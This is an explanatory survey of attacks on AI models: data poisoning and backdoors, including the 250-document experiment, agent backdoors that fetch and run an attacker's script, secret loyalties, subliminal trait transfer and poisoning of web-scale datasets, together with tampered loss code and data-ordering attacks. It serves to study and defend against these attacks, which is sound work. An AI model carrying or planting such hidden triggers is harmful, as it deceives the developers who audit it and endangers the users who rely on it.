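# Attacks on AI models themselves: training, architecture, weights and copying

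## The parts of a model and what an attacker can want from them

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question or a photograph, into outputs, such as an answer or a label. Its behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which programmers do not write by hand. A training process adjusts them until the program's outputs fit a set of example data. An attacker can interfere with training, alter the program or its weights afterwards, or try to obtain a copy of the model. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. The field also covers the better-known practice of feeding misleading inputs to a finished model.

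### What a neural network stores and computes

Almost every large model today is a neural network, whose computation can be written as f(x; θ). Here x is the input, turned into numbers, θ (theta) is all the weights, and f is the architecture, the fixed sequence of computations that uses those weights. A simple layer, one step in that sequence, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The next layer takes the results as its input. The architecture determines the number of layers and the order of operations, but θ contains what the model has learned, so two models with the same f can behave quite differently.

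*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of six openly released language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 61 layers and about 379 billion weights. All but the first three layers are "mixture-of-experts" layers. Each of these holds 192 alternative blocks of weights, and the model selects eight of them (plus one that is always on) for each piece of text, so it uses only about 24 billion weights on that piece. The main settings of the architecture fit in one column of a table, while the weights take up 758 gigabytes.

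A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, 250,624 of them in this case. A standard formula then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits 2 and 0, the first would have a probability of 0.88. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation. The logits carry much more information than the one token the user sees, which matters to anyone trying to reconstruct a model from its answers.

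Training sets the weights by many repetitions of a small correction known as gradient descent:

θ ← θ − η∇L

The arrow means "replace by". L, the loss, is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a batch of examples. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. ∇L, the gradient, lists how fast L would rise if each weight increased slightly. The minus sign moves each weight in the direction that lowers L, and η (eta), the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

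Suppose a model has one weight, f(x; θ) = θx, with θ currently 1, and is trained on one example, in which the input 2 should give 6. The model outputs 2. With squared error as the loss, L is (2 − 6)² = 16, and the gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. A learning rate of 0.05 moves θ from 1 to 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. Large models use refinements of this rule. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ elementary calculations.

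The rule works the same way whether or not an example is true, and no matter who supplied it. If an attacker edits the example so that the input 2 should give −6, the same arithmetic takes θ from 1 to −0.6. This is a simple case of data poisoning. An attacker can also change θ without touching the data, by changing η, the formula for L or the code that computes the gradient.

### From collected text to a running service

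Developers of a language model begin by collecting text. The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of training data, drawn from web pages, code, mathematics and other sources, and its pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which software had generated or rewritten. Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing. The largest K2-Horizon model learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on another 1.9 trillion that were more carefully selected. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at that point. The K2 Team published 380. A company that keeps its models secret also accumulates checkpoints, and a late one is probably worth nearly as much to a thief as the final weights.

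Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights, on less data and with a narrower aim. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and finished with a round of supervised fine-tuning. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker who can fine-tune the model further may be able to remove those refusals.

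The finished weights go into a file. K2-Horizon's 379.167 billion weights at two bytes each come to 758 gigabytes, the size the team lists. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values and four bits only 16, so the conversion rounds every weight to a nearby permitted value. This introduces a small error but makes the model smaller and faster. The K2 Team offers 23 quantized builds. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page gives a four-bit format for them. If every weight took four bits, the file would be about 1.4 terabytes. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot took the rounding into account during training, from supervised fine-tuning onward. If a developer or third party quantizes a model only after training, users run different weights from the ones training produced.

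Most commercial models then run behind an API, an interface through which customers' software sends inputs and receives outputs while the weights stay on the operator's servers. Other developers publish the file. The people who collect the data, train the model, host it and build applications on it often work for different organisations. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, find this more often in generative AI than in predictive systems such as classifiers. Ordinary access looks roughly like this:

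| Stage | Data | Code and architecture | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Anyone whose web pages the developer downloads; dataset publishers; the developer's data staff | Authors of the collection and filtering software | None yet |
| Pretraining | The developer's data staff | The developer's engineers; suppliers of outside libraries | Engineers with access to the training cluster and its checkpoints |
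| Fine-tuning | Annotators; customers who upload examples to a fine-tuning service | The developer, or a firm that adapts the model | Whoever runs the fine-tuning; customers change them indirectly |
| Storage and quantization | Little or none | Authors of the conversion and loading software | Staff with access to storage; for an open model, anyone who downloads it |
| Service over an API | Users, who supply inputs; owners of documents that the application retrieves | The operator and its cloud provider | The operator; users see only outputs |

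Attackers can enter at any of these points by illegitimate means. RAND's *Model Manipulation*, a short guide from the American research institute, lists compromised suppliers, insiders, stolen credentials, weak isolation and tampering with a model's packaging among these means.

### Three goals

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control and what the attacker knows. The goals come from ordinary computer security. An attack on integrity makes the model produce outputs that suit the attacker. For example, a vision system might read a stop sign as a speed limit, or a coding assistant might suggest insecure code. An attack on confidentiality obtains something secret. (Vassilev and colleagues call this "privacy", but note that "confidentiality" is the more common term in security.)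 An attack on availability keeps other people from using the model, for instance with poisoned data that ruin its accuracy or inputs designed to waste time and energy.

Confidentiality covers two assets, the training data and the model. A hospital may worry that outsiders could find out whose records went into a diagnostic model, while a company that spent heavily on training may worry more about losing its weights. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any single record, helps protect the training data, but as Vassilev and colleagues point out, it gives no guarantee against extraction of the model itself. A developer that publishes its weights, as the K2 Team does, still cares about integrity, because its users need to know that the file they downloaded is the one the developer made.

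For generative models, the NIST taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions on the model. Goals and methods do not correspond one to one. Poisoned data can damage integrity or availability, and a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) can falsify outputs or leak information.

### Reading, writing and asking

The attacker's access matters as much as the goal. White-box access usually means that the attacker can read the weights, while black-box access means that they can only send inputs and look at outputs. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients to find directly which small change to an input, or to the weights, would have the largest effect. An attacker without them has to find this out by trial and error, or practise on a similar model and hope that the attack transfers. Black-box access varies between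 services. One may return only text, while another may also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens or let the customer adjust individual logits.

Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attacks more strictly, as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. They call everything between that and near-ignorance "gray-box". By this definition K2-Horizon is open to white-box attack, since the team released data and code along with the weights. Even an attacker who holds Kimi K3's weights could mount only a gray-box attack, because Moonshot has not disclosed the pretraining data. The strict definition makes sense for testing a defence against the worst case, but for most purposes possession of the weights separates a strong attacker from a weak one.

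Being able to read a model is also different from being able to change it. Anyone who downloads an open model can alter that copy, but other people's copies stay the same unless the attacker persuades them to install the altered one. Conversely, a person who slips text into a training set may influence the weights without ever seeing them. In model extraction, an attacker submits queries and works out information about the architecture or weights from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues describe extraction as often a step toward stronger attacks that need knowledge of the model.

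### Attacks that leave the model unchanged

Much of the public discussion of AI security concerns attacks on inputs. An adversarial example is an image or text altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. Prompt injection places instructions in the text that a language model reads, either in the attacker's own message or in a web page or document that the model later retrieves. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the one behind SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

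In the notation above, these attacks replace x with some x′, so the model computes f(x′; θ). The weights and architecture don't change, so a later user who sends a clean input gets the normal answer, although a poisoned document can affect every user whose application retrieves it. Poisoning and tampering replace θ or f, and the change remains in the model wherever it is copied or deployed.

The boundary between inputs and training data blurs when a system learns from its users. Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter, which Google continually updated with newly received messages. Each email was an input when it arrived and could later become training data.

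Other classifications divide the field differently. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), assigns twelve types of attack to four surfaces: training, model, input and output. It leaves out the theft of model files through a hacked network device because such a theft does not touch training or inference. The NIST taxonomy likewise leaves attacks on the surrounding computer platform to conventional cybersecurity. RAND's guide instead puts altering, replacing and stealing a model in a single class. This grouping is practical because the same stolen credential may allow all three, but it combines attacks on integrity with an attack on confidentiality.

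*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by their source and target. Poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's refusals) run from data to model, while extraction runs from one model to another. This scheme helps show how attacks interact. For example, poisoning can make it easier to find out whose data a model was trained on, and a backdoor can make later extraction less effective. The scheme is less useful for showing how long an attack's effects last, because it groups jailbreaks, which work only on the inputs containing them, with poisoning, which stays in the weights. The NIST division between training and deployment is more useful to a defender who must decide whether to block an input or replace the model.

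### Why a copy is worth having

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Models of that size exist, and anyone can download several from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer a terabyte in a little over two hours, and an ordinary portable disk can hold it.

Training costs far more. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train, at a cost of about $490 million. Epoch calculated the cost from the chips' rental price and got the same result from hardware depreciation and electricity. But both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch inferred largely from vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement does little to confirm that number.

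At the low end, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that training the base model behind DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, cost $5.576 million. No published account used here gives either model exactly a trillion weights, but a rough comparison is enough. If the disk and bandwidth for copying cost $1,000, a generous allowance, then training cost over 5,000 times as much as copying for DeepSeek and about 490,000 times as much for Grok 4.

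Even these ratios understate what a copier avoids paying. The DeepSeek figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments, which can take up most of a budget. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion. For the final training run of GPT-4.5, one of the main models of that period, it assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The upper figures give about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion. Salaries are an additional cost. In an older Epoch AI analysis, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a model.

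The copier still has to pay for servers to run the model, as the rightful owner does, and the K2 Team intends its largest model for servers with several processors. But the copier skips the research, the failed experiments and the training run.

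## Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add or change training examples can give a model a backdoor that stays hidden until an input contains the trigger, a word or pattern the attacker chooses. Owners rarely notice, because the examples they use to measure accuracy don't contain the trigger.

### Two rules in one set of weights

Training lowers the total loss over all the examples, and the poisoned ones count like the rest:

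L(θ) = Σ_clean ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + Σ_poisoned ℓ(f(x + t; θ), y*)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, y is the correct output, x + t is the input with trigger t added, and y* is the output the attacker wants. A model that ignored the trigger would get the poisoned examples wrong, and a model that always produced y* would get the clean ones wrong. The total loss is therefore lowest when the weights make the model produce y for ordinary inputs and y* for inputs with the trigger.

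Adding one weight to the one-weight model from the previous section shows this. Let f = θ₁x + θ₂t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In the clean example, the input 2 should give 6, and in the poisoned example, the same input with the trigger should give −6. Setting θ₁ to 3 and θ₂ to −12 fits both. Because t is 0 in clean examples, they contribute nothing to the gradient for θ₂, and a million more of them would leave the backdoor unchanged. In a real network, each weight affects many behaviors, so clean training does disturb the backdoor to some extent, but there is no general reason to expect clean data to dilute it in proportion to the data's volume.

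In the best-known early demonstration, *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained networks to read handwritten digits, adding copies of the training images with one bright pixel in the corner and a false label. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a normally trained network, which was 99.5 per cent accurate. On images with the pixel, the networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

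Gu and colleagues then used photographs of American traffic signs and made the trigger a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90.3 per cent of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for the normal network. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. A picture of a bomb worked as a trigger on 94.2 per cent of stop signs, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, a drop that an attentive owner might have noticed.

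Later researchers call figures like that 90.3 per cent the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's chosen output. This rate means little without the accuracy on clean inputs, since a model that classified every sign as a speed limit would score 100 per cent. Some researchers also test near-triggers, patterns that resemble the trigger but should not set off the backdoor.

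The attacker in *BadNets* was the company that trained the model, so it could adjust the learning rate as well as the data, and it could poison 10 per cent of the training set. Someone who can only post text on the web cannot poison that large a share of a language model's training data.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe because an attacker would have to plant so much text unnoticed. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a percentage was the right measure.

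The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, the ratio an earlier study had found to make the best use of a fixed computing budget, so the largest trained on about 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

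Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, then a fixed trigger string, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was meant to cause a denial of service, in which the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To measure this, Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 passages it had not trained on, with the trigger and, as a control, without it, and compared the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and it is low for predictable prose and very high for random tokens.

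An increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and 500 gave much the same result. The attack failed with 100. The backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training in small and large models, after each had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the share is

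420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent,

about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-weight model on its usual 12 billion tokens, the same documents make up 0.0035 per cent. The share fell more than twentyfold and the attack worked equally well.

The team also tested a more specific behaviour than gibberish on Pythia, a family of open models with published intermediate checkpoints. They resumed training of the 6.9-billion-weight version from the halfway point, with examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many the model had processed. Poisoned examples were less effective when heavily concentrated in a few batches, perhaps because the backdoor needs a certain number of separate weight updates and each batch produces only one.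 Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

*TARE* (2026), a study of backdoor defences, also found that attack success levelled off at 250 poisoned documents, using a Pythia model with 410 million weights. This confirms the earlier result with different code, though the model is smaller than any in the original pretraining runs.

### Larger models and harder behaviours

The experiment supports only the claim that, for a given simple behaviour, the amount of clean data makes little difference over the range that Souly and colleagues tested. Current models train on far more data. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 17 trillion tokens, 65 times as many as the 13-billion-weight model, and 250 documents would make up about one in 40 million of those tokens. The results don't indicate a size at which the pattern would stop holding, but nobody has published a test at that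 scale. The models in the main experiment also had no fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour would persist through later training and whether the finding extends to more complex behaviours.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They put all the poison in the pretraining data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it, so the attacker could change what happens on the victim's machine at any time by editing the script.

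The form of the poisoned documents and the choice of trigger both made a large difference. Some documents were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Others were ordinary-looking technical notes, such as a record of a software change, which stated that the trigger called for the command. The notes worked much better, perhaps because fine-tuning on clean conversations overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a supposed fact. If the trigger is a rare string of Japanese punctuation, the attacker has to get it to the agent, for example through a web page the agent reads. A file path containing the word "anthropic" may appear in a user's own request, so the attacker need not plant anything after training.

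When technical notes made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, the path trigger worked on 92.7 per cent of test prompts in the 4-billion-weight agent, and the rare string worked on 10.5 per cent. These figures are generous because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared even once. They argue that an attacker also gets many chances. On test prompts without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

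The lowest dose that Hu and colleagues tested can be roughly compared with the gibberish experiment. It was 2,500 short documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the data, and the rare string worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts. Those documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in a model three times the size, so the 250-document result does not apply to this behaviour. The comparison can't show whether the more complicated behaviour or the clean fine-tuning explains the difference, and it rests on a single training run. Chance matters a good deal, since at the full 0.1 per cent dose the run with the same seed reached 20.0 per cent, while the average over three runs was 10.5 per cent.

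*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) isolates the effect of complexity better, because it compares two behaviours fine-tuned into the same 7-billion-weight model in the same way. Teaching the model to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase took fewer than 900 training samples, and it then worked every time. Teaching it to encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician, and only with users who already held suitable views, took the whole set of about 60,000 conversations and worked around 70 per cent of the time. Many of those conversations were examples of refusing in similar situations, so fewer than 60,000 were poisoned, but that was still far more than the fixed phrase needed.

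The effect of model size is unclear, because two experiments found opposite trends. In the agent experiment, the path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of poisoning survived fine-tuning better in a smaller model. Their poison had no trigger and was meant to make a model favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Fine-tuning left about 40 per cent of the effect in a model with 65 million weights and less than 15 per cent in one with 1.3 billion. A general preference may be easier to overwrite than a rule that ordinary examples do not change, like the one in the two-weight model above. Extending either trend to a model with hundreds of billions of weights would be a guess.

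### How poison enters web-scale data

All of these experiments put the poison directly into the training set, but an outsider has to get it there first. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods that exploit the way researchers publish large datasets.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys them can serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues checked ten popular datasets and found that $1,000 would buy control of between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of the images in each. For LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, control of 0.01 per cent would have cost $60. The buyer can't change the captions, which are fixed in the list.

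Their other method targeted Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots for others to download. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore predict to the minute when it will reach a given page and make an edit just beforehand, so that the snapshot captures the edit before editors revert it. The team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

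To protect against expired domains, Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does, so a downloader can reject any file that no longer matches. Six of the ten datasets adopted these checks, and the team supplied a patch for the most popular download tool. Hashes also reject images that a website has only resized or recompressed, so downloaders lose some legitimate data. For snapshots, the team recommended visiting pages in random order, or holding edits back long enough for moderators to revert them. They notified Wikipedia, but report no change there comparable to the six datasets' adoption of hashes.

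Hashes can't help if the text was already poisoned when the dataset's maintainers collected it. Graf and colleagues studied one way this could happen, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many training sets. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They then replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through the software behind an open training set. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

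0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Targeting only pages with comments would reduce that estimate to about 6,300, if every comment got past moderators and spam filters. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so they did not measure how many comments would get through.

This result is also hard to combine with the gibberish experiment because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents there averaged 1,680 tokens, most of them random. Developers also increasingly use software to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about companies. So gibberish, the behaviour with the best evidence for a low, constant dose, is among the easier ones to remove.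 Plausible prose, which worked best in the agent experiment, is probably more likely to survive rewriting.

### Fine-tuning and preference data

Annotators and customers who supply fine-tuning data can also poison it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model from Meta to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Each poisoned example contained a harmful question, the trigger and a compliant answer. For each one, the team added a matching example without the trigger, in which the model refused. These refusals keep the model from complying when the trigger is absent, and on their own they look like ordinary safety data. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. The team saw the same pattern when it fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public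 service.

However, the required number varies widely between attacks. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to give a 4-billion-weight agent a backdoor that makes hidden calls to outside software. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90 per cent success rate, even when those examples made up almost half the data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports reliable backdoors from 23 examples in a model with 1.5 billion weights and from 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The required number is therefore "near-constant" only in the sense that it changes little as clean data increases, which does not give defenders a number to use as a safety limit.

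Preference data offer a less direct route. Annotators compare two answers to a prompt, and a separate reward model learns to score the answer they chose above the one they rejected. The usual loss for one comparison is

ℓ = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference between scores into a probability. A malicious annotator chooses the harmful answer whenever the prompt contains the trigger. The reward model learns to score harm highly in that case, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce what scores well. The attacker never writes an answer that the language model copies, only a choice between two.

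Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack of this kind by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, and a 2024 benchmark by Tingchen Fu and colleagues that extends such attacks to methods without a separate reward model. According to their review, none of the earlier work on poisoning after pretraining examined how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and much of it reported only percentages. It is therefore unknown whether a near-constant number of corrupted comparisons would be enough. Results from ordinary fine-tuning may not apply, because the poison's effect has to pass from the reward model to the language model, which is an extra step.

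### Subliminal learning

All the attacks so far involve training examples that a reader could in principle recognise as wrong, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case without any. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. The experimenters take a language model with a trait such as an obsession with cats, called the teacher, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune another model, the student, on those lists. The student names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal, although the data contain only numbers.

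*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which adapts the procedure, describes two controls that address the obvious objections: a strict filter that discards anything except well-formed number lists, and a comparison student trained on lists from a model without the trait. Each student trains on 10,000 lists. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open Chinese model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the general finding for the Qwen model, with some differences in the size of the effect from animal to animal.

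Cloud and colleagues also found that the effect disappears if the teacher and student come from different base models. A short calculation shows why shared starting weights would matter. Suppose both models start from the weights θ₀, and acquiring the trait moved the teacher to θ₀ + δ. For a small δ, the two models' outputs on any input x differ by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. One step of gradient descent that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by η(g·δ)g. The part of this change that lies along δ is proportional to

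η(g·δ)²,

which is never negative, whatever x is. Imitating the teacher on lists of numbers can therefore move the student towards the teacher's weights in general, including whatever produces the love of cats. A student that started from other weights has no such relation to δ. The calculation is only approximate, since a real student copies sampled text rather than exact outputs, and it says nothing about how strong the trait will be.

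*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested the condition with a skill, counting letters in words. The teacher had learned to do this with 97.6 per cent accuracy. The student started from the same base model and trained on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated prompts, after which its accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points. A student trained on the base model's answers to the same prompts showed no gain. When the experimenters trained only one type of layer in both teacher and student, the student's gain reached 32.5 points. A student from another model family scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control.

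The effect may also depend on the fine-tuning method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA. If so, other kinds of training would be less vulnerable. Outsiders can't check this for the OpenAI models because the company doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

A content filter, whether a person, a keyword list or another model, checks what each example contains. Here every example is a valid list of numbers, so deleting every mention of cats removes nothing. The trait is present only as a slight shift in which numbers the teacher tends to produce, spread over thousands of lists, and it affects a student whose weights respond to that shift in the same way. Instead of filtering by content, a developer could refuse data from models whose history it does not know, particularly models built on the same base as its own.

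Even that precaution may be too narrow. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) modified the technique in *Phantom Transfer* and report that it works regardless of which model produces the data and which trains on them. They used it to plant password-triggered behaviours, and the attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example.

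## Interference with the training procedure

A model can acquire a backdoor even if every example in its training set is clean. Besides the data, each weight update depends on the code that computes the loss, the order in which examples arrive and, when several parties train a model together, how they combine their updates. An attacker who controls any of these other factors can change the weights without altering any stored examples.

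### A second objective in the loss code

Developers take much of their training code from open-source projects with dozens of contributors. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attacker who secretly changes the code that computes the loss. The paper calls the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model, and needs to know only the general type of task.

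The altered function receives a batch of clean examples and computes the normal loss. It then copies some of the examples in memory, adds a trigger, changes their labels and computes a loss on those as well. The function returns

ℓ = α₀ℓ_main + α₁ℓ_backdoor,

and the rest of the program treats this as the ordinary loss. The model learns two rules, as it would from poisoned data, but the poisoned examples exist only for a moment in memory. Anyone who checks the hashes of the dataset, or reads every example in it, will find nothing wrong.

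The attacker can't tune α₀ and α₁ by trial and error. If α₁ is too small, the model won't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, accuracy on clean inputs will suffer. The malicious code therefore sets the coefficients during training, using non-negative values that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. For example, if the main gradient is (3, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (0, 1), the shortest combination uses α₀ = 0.1 and α₁ = 0.9, which gives (0.3, 0.9). Its dot product with either gradient is 0.9, so a small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate.

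Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the method on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. With a single pixel as the trigger, the model labelled 99 per cent of triggered images "hen", while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 69.1 to 68.9 per cent. Another model, which rated film reviews, labelled 98 per cent of those mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive, so ordinary reviewers could set off the backdoor without knowing it. A third model counted the faces in a photograph, but when the trigger was present its output encoded which of four people was in the picture, with 62 per cent accuracy.

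These models are small (the text model has 82 million weights), but the method doesn't obviously depend on size. Computing the extra loss takes time and memory. The code can reduce this overhead by waiting until training has nearly finished, or by attacking only a tenth of the batches. A developer would notice the remaining slowdown only if they knew how long the run should have taken.

Reviewers can find the malicious code by reading it, but the tests that came with popular libraries in 2020 checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose also checking the computational graph, the record of operations that lead from the input to the loss. The backdoor loss needs an extra pass through the model, which changes the graph. An expert would approve and sign the correct graph once, and the training program would compare its own graph with it at every step, since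 a backdoor can take hold even if the code attacks only some steps. The defence assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code. Someone who can also change the optimiser, or the program that makes the comparison, could get around it.

### The order of the examples

Training usually computes each gradient on a small batch of examples, a method known as stochastic gradient descent. A random batch gives the right gradient on average, though any one batch may be far off. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, exploited the fact that developers rarely check whether the order really is random. After N batches, the weights are

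θ₁ − η Σ_j ∇L_j + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} H_j∇L_k + smaller terms,

where θ₁ is the starting point, all derivatives are taken there, and H_j is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on batch j. The single sum is the same in any order. The double sum pairs each batch with those that came before it, so it changes when the order changes.

The order of training examples can change the final weight even in a model with only one weight, θ. Suppose θ starts at 0, the input is always 1, and two examples have targets 2 and −2, with squared error and a learning rate of 0.25. Training on the target 2 moves θ to 1, and training on the target −2 then moves it to −0.5. In the opposite order, θ ends at 0.5, so the later example has the greater influence in both cases.

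Malicious code in the operating system, the storage system or the data loader could control the order in which a model sees its training data. In the black-box version, the attacker trains a small substitute model on the same batches. During the first epoch (one pass through the data), the code only records examples. After that, it sorts them by the substitute's loss, for instance from easy to hard. It can reorder whole batches, or regroup individual examples so that each batch contains examples of similar difficulty. Shumailov and colleagues tried four sorting rules on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a dataset of news articles. The table gives the range of test accuracy, in per cent, across the four rules. "Fresh" means that the run drew new batches in each epoch.

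| Order of the data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91 | 76 | 91 |
| Whole batches moved | 78–80 | 51–54 | 90–92 |
| Whole batches moved, fresh | 89–90 | 72–75 | 90–91 |
| Examples regrouped | 26–31 | 18–31 | 57–89 |
| Examples regrouped, fresh | 11–35 | 57–62 | 50–89 |

Reordering whole batches had no effect on the news classifier and little effect on the image classifiers when the batches were fresh. Regrouping the examples into different batches did much more damage, although a developer would probably notice that the classifier had stopped working. Interference in a single epoch was harder to spot. When batches were reordered only in epoch 10, a CIFAR-10 model was still 3 percentage points less accurate than normal at epoch 100. Each figure comes from a single run.

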